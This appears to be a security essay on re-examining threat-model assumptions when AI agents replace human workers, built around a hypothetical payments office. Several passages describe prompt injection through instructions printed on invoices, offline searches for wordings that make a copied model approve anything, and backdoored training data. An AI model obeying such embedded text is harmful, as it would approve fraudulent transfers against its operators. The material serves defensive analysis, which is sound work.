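# Whether threat models built for human-run systems stay valid when AI components are added

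## What a threat model assumes, and the parts an AI component can play

A threat model sets out what an organisation wants to protect, who or what could harm it, by which routes, and which assumptions the analysis rests on. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what people are building, what could go wrong with it, what they will do about that, and whether they did it well enough.

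Many threat models describe systems in which people approve payments, read alerts and install updates. Organisations now give some of this work to AI components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Attackers use the same technology. A threat model written before these changes may still describe its system correctly, or parts of it may have become wrong without anyone noticing. To find out, an analyst has to examine the claims it depends on.

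### Assumptions, controls and trust boundaries

*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) advises people who write internet standards on how to discuss security. It defines a threat model narrowly, as a description of the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. The model is used to identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. The paper's own model of the internet assumes that the computers at either end of a conversation have not been compromised, and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between them and can read, remove, alter or forge any packet. Engineers who accept this model will put much more effort into protecting messages in transit than into dealing with an intruder who is already inside one of the computers.

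An assumption is a claim about people, machines or surroundings that a threat model relies on but does not enforce, such as the claim that the end computers are sound. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes that such claims may or may not be true. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a password or a second signature. The glossary of NIST, the United States standards institute, describes *security controls* as safeguards and countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Controls also rely on assumptions. A company that keeps logs so that users cannot later deny what they did assumes that nobody can tamper with the logs.

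A trust boundary is the line where people and programs stop accepting data or requests without checking them. The checks must establish who is asking, whether they have permission, and whether the data has the right form. Prefactor's *Trust Boundary*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives the line between an AI agent's internal context and an external tool as one example.

Assumptions are less orderly in practice than textbook definitions suggest. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 written assumptions from 96 threat models of a single system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. The participants used STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service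 and elevation of privilege. They used 58 per cent of the assumptions written by students, and 74 per cent of those written by experts, to exclude threats from further analysis. One participant, for instance, assumed that the company stores its encryption keys safely, which removed stolen keys from the analysis.

Two other findings matter more when a system changes. Seventy per cent of the students' assumptions, and 58 per cent of the experts', gave a condition without saying what it implied for any threat. If the condition stops holding, a later reader cannot tell from the document which excluded threat to reconsider. Only about 9 per cent of all the assumptions referred to an attacker, even implicitly. The sample was modest, and 91 of the 96 participants were master's students, who worked on paper for two and a half hours and considered only threats from outside the system, so the study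 is weak evidence of how experienced analysts treat insiders. Still, the findings are consistent with the advice in Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling*, a practitioners' guide, to start from the system itself because attackers and assumptions may be harder to list.

### A payments office

In a hypothetical office, two clerks must both approve any large transfer. This control is common. NIST's catalogue entry, reproduced as myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, recommends approval by two people to reduce the risk from insiders, and suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair does not have time to conspire. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government guideline, explains that malicious collusion between two authorised people is much less likely than misconduct by one.

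The office now replaces one clerk with an AI agent, meaning an AI component that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The agent opens the invoice, compares it with the purchase order, looks up the supplier, and approves the transfer or holds it. The payment software still requires and receives two approvals, so the procedure is formally unchanged.

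But the office had relied on at least six facts about its clerks, and it probably wrote down none of them. The most important is that each clerk judges the invoice separately, so a wrong payment goes out only if both make a mistake or take a bribe. If the remaining clerk starts approving whatever the agent has approved, the record will still show two approvals even though only the agent judged the invoice.

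The clerks also tire, so the office set shifts and limited each day's approvals. The agent may be an improvement here, since software does not lose concentration late in the afternoon. Fear of dismissal and prosecution can deter a clerk from taking a bribe, but nothing comparable deters the agent. Clerks also work at human speed, which limits how many bad transfers can go through before somebody reconciles the accounts in the evening. An agent that goes wrong at 9:00 a.m. could approve every transfer in the queue by 9:05, much too early for the evening reconciliation to stop them.

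Clerks also make mistakes, such as swapping digits or picking a supplier with nearly the right name, and the office has other checks to catch these slips. An agent's errors may follow a different pattern that nobody has built a check for.

The sixth fact, too obvious for an analyst to have recorded, is that clerks do not obey text printed on an invoice. If an invoice said that its supplier needed no further verification, a clerk would find that odd and might telephone someone. A language model receives both the invoice and its own instructions as text, so it may act on the line. This attack is called prompt injection. David Brauchler, a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, says that a model that handles untrusted data "becomes an agent of that data". The invoice always came from outside the trust boundary, but its author may now be able to give instructions to a component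 inside it.

### Asset, control, privileged worker, attacker's tool

An AI component can play several roles in a threat model, and each puts different assumptions at risk. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024) identifies three roles for machine learning models: asset, control and threat actor. This section calls the third "privileged worker", for reasons given below, and adds a fourth role for models that attackers run themselves.

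As an asset, the component is something worth stealing, copying or damaging. The assets NCC Group lists include any secrets in the training data or the model's standing instructions, the model's structure, the interfaces it can call, and the computing power behind it. In the payments office, the standing instructions might include the amount below which the agent makes only a cursory check. A fraudster who got the agent to reveal that figure would know to keep each invoice below it. An attacker can also corrupt the training data to change what the agent later approves.

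An AI component acts as a control when its job is to prevent harm. NCC Group analyzes a factory in which a model shuts down production when it detects a danger to life. The model can fail by leaving the machines running when people are at risk or by stopping them when nothing is wrong. NCC Group recommends that engineers keep the model and tune it until false alarms are tolerably rare. They should also add fixed checks for conditions they already know to be dangerous, with a failsafe that halts the machines whatever the model's output. The payments agent is also a control, since its approval is the second signature on a transfer. If it approves a transfer wrongly, the clerk is the only other safeguard.

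When NCC Group calls a model a threat actor, it means that the model, like a privileged worker, has legitimate access and can cause harm through it. It does not claim that the model has hostile aims. Anyone who can get text in front of a model may be able to steer it, so NCC Group proposes that designers give the model no access they would refuse to that person. In one of its scenarios, a language model can read several users' financial records in order to compare them. A customer who cannot open another customer's records directly may be able to induce the model to fetch them. The remedy is to use ordinary access controls outside the model to limit it to the permissions of whichever user it is serving.

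NCC Group also describes dividing the work between two models. One takes requests from trusted users and can act on them. The other handles untrusted documents and can change nothing, and ordinary program code sends its output directly to the user, bypassing the model that can act. Adapted to the payments office, a model with no access to payments would read each invoice, and program code would accept from it only an amount, an account number and a supplier's name, each in a fixed format. This would keep instructions hidden in an invoice from reaching the approving agent, but a false account number could still get through, so ordinary invoice fraud would remain possible.

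According to the same analysis, determined attackers can get past all defences inside the model, such as hidden marker strings that reveal when its behaviour has shifted, or a second model that monitors the first. This judgement dates from February 2024 and is based on scenarios and reported incidents, not measured rates of success or failure, so it is better evidence for where to place controls than for how often any particular control fails.

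Finally, the component may be an attacker's tool, which need never enter the office. NCC Group's list of attacks includes a similar case. Many trained models are free to download, so an attacker who can guess a victim's set-up may run a copy of it at home and try one input after another without alerting anyone. A forger could refine an invoice until the copy approves it. Even an office that kept both its clerks and bought no AI would have to revisit its assumptions about how many attackers there are, how fast they work, what skills they need and what an attempt costs them.

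A single component can play several parts at once. The payments agent is a control because its approval counts, a privileged worker because it can reach the payment system, and an asset because its instructions are worth reading to an attacker. An analyst who treats it as only one of these will miss the assumptions that apply to the others.

### Three answers and four verdicts

Practitioners give three broad answers to whether older threat models still work when AI is added. The first is that they suffice if people apply them. NCC Group concludes that systems with machine learning models "do not necessarily require novel security practices", because their risks match known risks in existing platforms, though it first lists many new ways to attack them. The second is that the old models need new categories. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues that organisations must extend their security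 processes so that defenders can reason about how adversaries influence an AI component, and *STRIDE-AI* adapts STRIDE, Microsoft's threat checklist, for machine learning. *TRACE* (2026) objects that STRIDE's categories leave out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised, a criticism that is not specific to AI but applies fairly strongly to the payments agent. The third answer is that the models were already wrong and AI exposes this. The closest precedent comes from the internet standards community and does not concern AI. In a draft on the internet threat model, Lazanski objected that people had assumed end computers were sound and so concentrated on securing communications, while attacks on the end computers kept growing.

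Each of these answers applies to whole threat models, which seems too coarse in the case of the payments office. Only some of the office's assumptions still hold once the agent is added, so each assumption has to be judged separately and given one of four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Illustration from the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | The assumption held before the AI component arrived, and evidence shows that it holds now | The bank releases no large transfer on one approval; tests before and after the change confirm it |
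| No longer valid | The assumption held before and fails now because of what AI changed | Approvers ignore instructions printed on an invoice |
| Never valid | Evidence from before the AI component already contradicts the assumption | Every clerk has a strong password and keeps it secret; an old audit found passwords on notes under keyboards |
| Not established | Nobody has evidence good enough to say whether the assumption holds | The agent and the remaining clerk seldom miss the same forgery |

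The password example is based on a real case. A participant in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study assumed that all employees had memorized an unguessable password and kept it secret, because they had been trained in password management.

The right repair depends on whether an assumption is "no longer valid" or was "never valid". If the office replaces the agent with the clerk, it regains an approver who ignores orders written on invoices, but its passwords stay weak because they were weak before the agent arrived. An analyst who blamed the agent for the passwords would fix the wrong thing. Van Landuyt and Joosen note that an assumption can lose its validity as a system or its surroundings change, but showing that this has happened requires knowing that the assumption was once valid. The office may never have tested whether its two clerks judged separately, even if that assumption seemed to work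 for years. If so, the assumption was already "not established" long before the agent arrived.

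## How an assumption is shown to hold, and how it is checked again after a change

The payments office could have tested whether its two clerks judged invoices independently by slipping forgeries into the queue and counting how often both clerks missed the same one. Without such a test, the office trusted the clerks only out of habit.

Analysts usually back an assumption with a mathematical proof, a long record of use without failure, an attempt by hired experts to break in, or statistics on past incidents. Each supports a different kind of claim, and a change to the system can invalidate any of them.

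### Proof against a stated attacker

A security proof starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, and shows that some bad outcome is impossible if they hold. For example, Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that the proof of its security depends on the assumption that a certain calculation is too hard for an attacker. While its assumptions hold, a proof is the best evidence available because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it cannot show that the assumptions themselves hold.

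A protocol from 1978 shows how much can hang on a premise. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder described how two computers could convince each other of their identities. Each participant has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Leaving aside the steps in which the participants look up each other's keys, Alice and Bob exchange three messages:

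1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so when it comes back she concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob reasons the same way about Alice when he receives the third message. Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol with a formal logic in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989). They allowed for hostile intruders on the network, but stated that they did not try to deal with an untrustworthy participant.

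In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack that uses such a participant. Mallory has a valid key, and Alice opens a conversation with him. He decrypts her first message, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, who believes that Alice has contacted him. Mallory cannot read Bob's reply, which is encrypted for Alice, but he can pass it on to her. Alice recognises her own number in the reply, assumes that it came from Mallory, and sends Bob's number back to Mallory, encrypted with Mallory's key. Mallory forwards the number to Bob, who is now sure that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can order a transfer from Alice's account. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice would see a name other than Mallory's and stop.

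Mallory did not need to break the encryption, because people had relied for 17 years on the premise that everyone with a valid key was honest. That premise may have been reasonable inside one laboratory, but it was not on a network open to strangers. The payments agent also has valid credentials, and someone may be able to manipulate it with a forged invoice. A proof based on the assumption that everyone with credentials is honest would not cover that agent, however carefully mathematicians had checked the proof.

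### A clean record and the rule of three

Most offices have no proof that their assumptions hold. They have a record, such as 3,000 invoices paid without a mistake, and can use simple statistics to work out how strongly that record supports an assumption.

Suppose that each payment goes wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n payments in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

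(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate when n independent uses produce no failures.

For 3,000 invoices the bound is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of no wrong payments in 3,000 invoices is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 0.05. The true rate may be far lower, but that can't be established from this record. An office with this record that pays 50,000 invoices a year could still average as many as 50 wrong payments a year.

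Even this modest bound depends on conditions that offices seldom check. Failures have to be noticed, because an undetected forgery is recorded as a success. The payments also have to be reasonably independent, and 3,000 monthly bills from the same dozen suppliers provide much less evidence than 3,000 bills from unrelated suppliers. Most importantly, the next payment has to resemble the earlier ones.

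When the office replaces a clerk with an agent, the last condition fails, because the 3,000 payments are evidence only about the two clerks. For the clerk and the agent together, n is zero and the rule gives no bound. The office can recover some of the evidence by running the agent on old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. If the agent gets 3,000 of these right, the office again has a bound of one in 1,000, though only for the agent alone and for ordinary invoices. If the agent makes one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the office would need roughly 4,700 invoices to reach one in 1,000. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance for people who build such systems, notes that a generative model can give different outputs for the same input, so the agent may mishandle an invoice it previously handled correctly.

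An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes method to defeat it, undermines the calculation more. The rate p is an average over the invoices that arrive. If q(x) is the share of invoices of type x, and f(x) is the chance that the office pays such an invoice wrongly, then p is the sum of q(x) × f(x) over all types. A type that always causes a wrong payment hardly affects p if honest suppliers almost never send it, but an attacker can choose to send that type.

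Suppose that one wording in a million makes the agent approve anything. Then 3,000 ordinary invoices have a 99.7 per cent chance of passing without incident, but a forger who has found the wording can make the agent fail every time. Finding such a wording may not be very hard. If one random variation in 1,000 works, a forger has an even chance of finding one within about 700 attempts. A clerk who received 700 strange invoices would call the police long before the last one, but a forger with a copy of the model can make the attempts at home.

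A clean record was poor evidence that a system could withstand determined fraudsters even when clerks did all the work. It is even weaker evidence when an agent is involved, because a forger can search for weaknesses with little effort and reuse any he finds.

### Ariane 5 and the record of another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after ignition. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software ran in the inertial reference systems, two identical units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement.

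One function of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, as it did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it. The Board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

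The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a fixed upper limit. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might exceed such a limit, and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer's workload was capped and because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number passed the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running the same software, shut down 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

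The assumption got past good engineers and extensive reviews. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units. As a result, nobody tested them on that trajectory, and engineers replaced them with software stand-ins in the full flight simulations. The source code gave no reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the quantity of documents hid the decision from outside reviewers. The Board saw "a definite risk in assuming" that use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

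Every Ariane 4 flight had added to a clean record, but none had followed Ariane 5's trajectory. The assumption about velocity was "no longer valid" in the strict sense, because it had held on Ariane 4 and a known change then made it false.

The backup unit relied on a different assumption, that failures would be random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. A design error affects both units because they run the same program. Ariane 4 had the same weakness, but its flights never exposed it. An office that replaced both of its clerks with copies of one model would have much the same weakness, because both copies could make the same error.

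The Board's most useful recommendations for threat models were to declare the operating limits of every mission-critical device and to give documents that justify a design the same attention as code. If the units' specification had declared a maximum horizontal velocity, someone could have compared it with the new trajectory.

### Hostile experts and incident data

Organisations hire testers to attack their systems because testers try inputs that ordinary use does not produce. A successful attack disproves the assumption that nobody could get in, but a failed one shows only that those testers did not find a way with the time, money and knowledge of the system they had. A useful test report therefore records these resources and whether the testers could study the defence and adjust their methods. This matters a great deal for prompt injection, where defences that resisted a fixed list of attacks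 have later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Such results also go out of date when the system has not changed. If five people could not break into a payment system in two weeks, the organisation may have reasonably concluded that most criminals would give up sooner. A criminal who can run an automated search for two weeks at little cost may not give up, and the old test did not measure what such a criminal can do.

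Incident data show which routes real attackers take and how much harm they do, which neither proofs nor hired testers can show. But the data leave out everything that victims failed to notice or report, and studying rare attacks requires enormous samples. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. To find out whether a countermeasure reduces it, researchers would probably have to observe millions of users for several years.

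Attackers also choose among methods. A thief who can easily guess passwords has no reason to stand behind people and watch them type, so a low number of such thefts does not show that people hide their keyboards well. If AI changes which method is easiest, a threat that has been rare for ten years may become common within a year.

### Can anyone show that a security claim is false?

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that evidence of this kind has a more basic limit. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed later.

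Because no one can observe that a system is secure, Herley concludes that no observation can refute a claim that any given measure is necessary for security. Such a claim means that every secure system has the measure, so a critic would have to refute it with a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure. Herley mentions that he used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but someone who believes longer passwords are necessary can reply that no one has attacked the account yet.

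The paper's title suggests a broader claim than its argument supports. Herley says that one successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. He also distinguishes between premises of proofs that can be refuted and those that cannot. If designers wrongly assume that attackers cannot perform some calculation, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But nothing will ever reveal that they were wrong to assume attackers can obtain a file of scrambled passwords, so they will keep defending against a theft that cannot happen.

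Herley worries mainly about waste. A newly discovered attack can justify adding a measure, but no discovery can justify removing one, so the list only grows and nobody can rank its items. Claiming only that a measure "improves" security doesn't help, because if people with and without it fare equally well, its defenders can reply that, like a lifeboat, it makes a difference only in an emergency. Herley's partial remedy is for defenders to name in advance the conditions under which the measure should visibly improve outcomes. If those conditions occur and outcomes are the same with and without the measure, the claim is false.

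Herley's logic seems right for claims about an open-ended future, but his first step exempts claims that specify a period, and most practical questions are about rates over a period. If each of his 15 years without a break-in is treated as an independent trial, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 18 per cent a year, which is weak evidence but still evidence. Ten thousand such accounts with no break-in for a year would lower the bound to three in 10,000 and refute a prediction that 1 per cent of them would be broken into. Researchers can also compare rates between groups, as they have done with phishing training.

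A demonstration can confirm an assumption that attackers can do something, though nothing can refute it. For example, if a tester gets a payments agent to obey an instruction written on an invoice, that shows attackers can do the same.

Herley's argument is therefore less of an obstacle for old assumptions than it first appears. Most of the assumptions that Van Landuyt and Joosen collected exclude threats. Such an assumption is usually a claim that something will not or cannot happen, so an attack can refute it. The argument applies much more strongly to the long lists of new controls that vendors now recommend for AI. It also implies that "still valid" can mean only that people made a fair attempt to refute the assumption under stated conditions and failed. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science, and proposes that security claims should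 develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do.

There is no agreed standard for how hard people must test an assumption. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

### What analysts write down, and what they watch

An assumption has to be recorded before it can be retested. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2006) made this argument about trust assumptions, which are an engineer's decisions to rely on some part of a system, including its people, to behave as expected. These decisions determine how far the security analysis extends and which requirements it produces, even if the engineer makes them unknowingly. The paper's case study covers software for the Secure Electronic Transaction specification, a standard for card payments.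 In the payments office, the analyst who ended the analysis at the clerks' desks had made a trust assumption that the clerks would behave as expected.

Van Landuyt and Joosen found that analysts rarely put such decisions into words. Only 5 per cent of the assumptions in their collection explicitly relied on trust in somebody, and another 7 per cent did so implicitly. They also rejected 39 of the 602 assumptions written by students as implausible, counting only clear cases. One student, for example, had assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, but they reveal who has received and read a document.

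Van Landuyt and Joosen also found that 65 per cent of the assumptions referred to an element of the data flow diagram, the drawing of processes, stores and connections that analysts using the STRIDE checklist work from. They conclude that these assumptions must change when the diagram does. But when an AI agent replaces a clerk in the payments office, the diagram may hardly change, except perhaps for one label, because the same invoices arrive and the same approvals leave. An analyst who rereads the assumptions only when the diagram changes will reread them too late. It would be better to use a template by Adam Shostack that Van Landuyt and Joosen describe. For each assumption, it records what happens if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following it up.

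Safety engineers have gone further and treat assumptions as things to monitor. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2014) observes that general warning signs, such as maintenance backlogs, have had limited success. She proposes deriving warning signs from the assumptions behind a particular system's safety, so that each sign warns of a change in the validity of one assumption. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) that draw on her work distinguish assumptions that were "originally incorrect" from those that "became incorrect over time". These categories correspond closely to "never valid" and "no longer valid".

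The payments office could easily apply the idea. If it relies on the remaining clerk to judge invoices independently of the agent, it can track how often she disagrees with the agent and how long she spends on each invoice. A disagreement rate that drifts from 2 per cent towards zero might mean that the agent has improved or that the clerk has stopped reading the invoices. The office could find out which by planting a few forgeries. However, Leveson's method was designed for accidents, and a fraudster who knew about the indicator could keep his invoices from affecting it.

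### Methods for systems that contain AI

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tried out STRIDE with 57 students in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, and observed that organisations had adopted it widely before anybody had measured its cost and effectiveness. The newer methods for AI offer sensible ideas, but there is similarly little evidence so far that analysts who use them miss fewer threats.

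Microsoft is the most direct about which older assumptions fail. Traditional threat modelling was developed for software with known code paths, predictable outputs and fairly stable ways of failing, and it could treat untrusted input as mere data. Generative models break many of these assumptions, and once a model has tools and memory, one failure can quickly lead to others. Microsoft advises teams to start with what they want to protect, study the system as it actually operates rather than the version in the design documents, and repeat the exercise often.

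Microsoft also recommends setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood only to choose the response, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. The rule of three supports this advice. A team would need three million trials without a failure to show that the failure is rarer than one in a million, and a service with a billion interactions a day would have 1,000 failures daily at that rate. Microsoft's claim that traditional threat modelling assumes people can remove risks completely is less convincing, because Rescorla and Korver told designers in 2003 to rule some threats explicitly out of scope.

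*Threat Modeling for AI*, an asset-centric proposal from Intel researchers, aims to reduce the work of re-checking. In most existing frameworks, which work from the top down, an analyst takes one known attack, checks whether it would succeed against the product, then starts again for the next attack. In the Intel method, analysts examine the product once and record what an attacker could do to each of eight types of AI asset, such as training data, inputs and model parameters. A separate library lists what each known attack requires. When someone discovers a new attack, the analyst compares its requirements with the existing record, without analysing the product again.

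The method also requires analysts to justify what they assume about AI components that they buy or download and cannot inspect. They may cite the producer's reputation, documents about the component's origin, or the fact that many people use it and researchers have studied it. Writing the justification down is clearly better than leaving it unstated, but wide use is the sort of evidence that misled the Ariane engineers. In the researchers' own example, a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden pattern in the training data of a content filter so that the filter passes any image that contains the pattern. Honest users never send the pattern, so a million of them could use the filter without a suspicious result.

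*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes an earlier tool and tests it with users, who had to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform. The test measures agreement with the experts, who may also have overlooked something.

MAESTRO, a framework the Cloud Security Alliance is developing, divides a system of AI agents into seven layers, from the underlying model to the environment where agents interact. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) argue that STRIDE works well when trust boundaries are fixed, but that an agent decides while running which boundaries to cross. Their scanner, TITO, searches a program's code for chains of weaknesses across layers. In a sample agent, it found that user text reached the model unchecked and that the model's output went directly to tools that could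 run commands, change files and query a database.

Developers keep adding tools and rewriting instructions, so the threat model goes out of date within weeks. Leath and Huang's best idea is to have TITO examine every proposed code change and report only the threats that the change introduces. This would catch a new tool, but probably not a supplier's update to a model behind an unchanged interface, or a clerk who has stopped reading. Leath and Huang are promoting their own product and give no figures for missed threats or false alarms. They report that TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, a fair illustration of Herley's growing list.

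*Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025) is more conservative, keeping STRIDE and adding two categories, lack of accountability and misunderstanding. Novack sorted 25 threats to language models and agents listed by OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security. He placed seven in the new categories, which leaves 18 that fit the old ones. The count reflects one vendor's judgement, and it concerns how threats are classified more than how to defend against them. An attack on a clerk and an attack on an agent may both be "tampering" even though the control that stopped the first does nothing against the second. Novack himself includes some familiar threats among those whose controls need expanding.

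### A procedure for checking again

These methods start from the system with the AI component already in place. They help analysts find new threats, but are less useful for deciding whether an old assumption failed because of AI or had already failed. The following procedure is a synthesis. It does not appear in this form in any of the works above, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps analysts reach better verdicts.

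1. State the assumption so that some observation could contradict it, with a number and a period where possible. "Clerks are careful" will not do. "Clerks pay fewer than one forged invoice in 1,000" will.
2. Find the evidence from before the change, and note the conditions under which people gathered it. Then apply the test for "never valid": do these older data already contradict the assumption?
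3. Ask which human trait the evidence depended on, such as speed, fatigue, fear of punishment, typical mistakes or separate judgement.
4. Ask whether AI changes that trait, either because an AI component now does the work or because attackers now use AI.
5. Retest under the new conditions, with ordinary cases and with an adaptive attacker.
6. Give one of the four verdicts, and record what would reopen the question: a new model version, a new tool, or a new kind of attack.

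How many failures it takes to reject an assumption in step 2 depends on whether the assumption is absolute or about a rate. One counterexample disproves an absolute assumption. For example, a password on a note under a keyboard disproves the claim that every clerk keeps his password secret. An assumption about a rate can survive an occasional failure. Suppose the office assumed its clerks would pay fewer than one forgery in 1,000, and an old audit had planted 200 forgeries. If the clerks paid one of them, the assumption could still be true, because at a rate of one in 1,000 they would pay at least one in about 18 per cent of such audits. If they paid three, that would be strong evidence against the assumption, and the verdict would be "never valid", because at the same rate they would pay three or more in only about 0.1 per cent of audits.

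Often there are no older data, so a failed retest shows that the assumption is false now, but not whether AI made it false. The office can still repair the fault, but it should record the assumption's earlier status as "not established".

The payments office assumed that no approver could pass more than 60 transfers before the evening reconciliation, when someone checks the accounts. In a year of payment logs, the most one clerk approved in a day was 55, so the older data do not contradict the assumption. But a person needs several minutes to read an invoice, while the agent needs a second or two. In a trial, the agent clears a queue of 400 well before the evening check, so the verdict is "no longer valid". Had the logs shown a clerk approving 150 transfers in one day, the verdict would have been "never valid", and the office would have been exposed for years without knowing it. In either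 case, the payment software should refuse the sixty-first approval, which replaces the assumption with a control that the office can test directly.

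## Defences that never fitted human behaviour: cash machines, password rules and phishing training

The payments office had no old data on most of its assumptions. Such data do exist for three common defences: cash card PINs, rules that make people change their passwords every few months, and staff training to recognise phishing, which is the sending of fraudulent messages that lure people into giving away a password or running a harmful program. All three defences rely on assumptions about how people behave, and those assumptions failed in human-run systems, against attacks that needed no AI.

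### The thief that cash-machine designers expected

In 1992 hundreds of customers took British banks to court over phantom withdrawals, cash-machine debits that the account holder denies making. Their lawyers hired Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and read victims' statements. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he compared the frauds he found with the ones that designers had tried to prevent.

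Most cash machines used a version of an IBM system. The bank's computer encrypts the account number with a secret "PIN key", turns the result into decimal digits and takes the first four. It then adds an offset, digit by digit, so that customers can choose their own number. In Anderson's example the first four digits are 0224, the offset is 6565, and the customer types 6789. Anyone who learns the PIN key can forge a card for any account, so designers put most of their effort into protecting keys. To set up a machine, two officials each brought one part of a second key to the branch and typed it in. The bank's computer then used that key to encrypt the PIN key and send it to the machine. The goal was to prevent systematic fraud unless at least two members of staff colluded.

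Designers assumed that thieves would have the skills of a government signals agency. They also assumed that banks had people who could build a secure system out of the equipment, or would know to hire them.

The thieves Anderson found needed much less skill. Two men convicted in Winchester had stood in queues, watched customers type their PINs and picked up discarded receipts. The receipts showed the full account number, which the men copied onto blank cards. A dismissed technician had stolen over $80,000 in New York with the same trick several years earlier. Even so, the English bank that lost the most in the Winchester case kept printing the full number until mid-1992, when Anderson repeated the fraud on television. According to *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking*, a press account, the convicted fraudster Andrew Stone claimed to have taken £750,000 by such methods.

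Another large bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could put a victim's account number on his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. Criminals took 15 years to notice this, and until then the flaw would not have shown up in the bank's losses.

The two-person rule also failed in practice. Branch managers who held parts of a key gave them to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while he worked and many of the older ones thought typing was beneath them. One bank had kept thefts down with strict dual control over unissued cards and PINs, but its losses rose tenfold after it dropped the procedure to save money.

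Anderson also listed the technical weaknesses that most worried equipment makers. Only two cases on the list had led to losses, and he thought both could equally well count as implementation mistakes. He concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong".

Anderson's evidence is limited because he was working for the customers, withheld some material for legal reasons, and collected cases that can't be used to calculate shares of losses. But a senior scientist at the NSA, the American signals agency, told a workshop in 1993 that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation. Anderson also warned that thieves might change. Organised criminals in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and losses jumped when they started to target them. The assumption about thieves might therefore have become more accurate with time, but the assumption that banks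 would operate the equipment properly was "never valid".

### How the banks kept the error alive

In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When the customer complained, the bank did not believe her, and it discovered the thief only because he felt guilty and confessed. Most bankers outside the United States said their systems were infallible.

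English banks blamed disputed cash machine withdrawals on careless customers. They argued that a computer security problem would scatter these withdrawals at random around the country, whereas most happened near the customer's home or workplace. But a clerk who steals from local customers also produces withdrawals near their homes, so the location can't show whether staff theft or carelessness was the cause. The banks nevertheless took each new local theft as further proof that customers were to blame.

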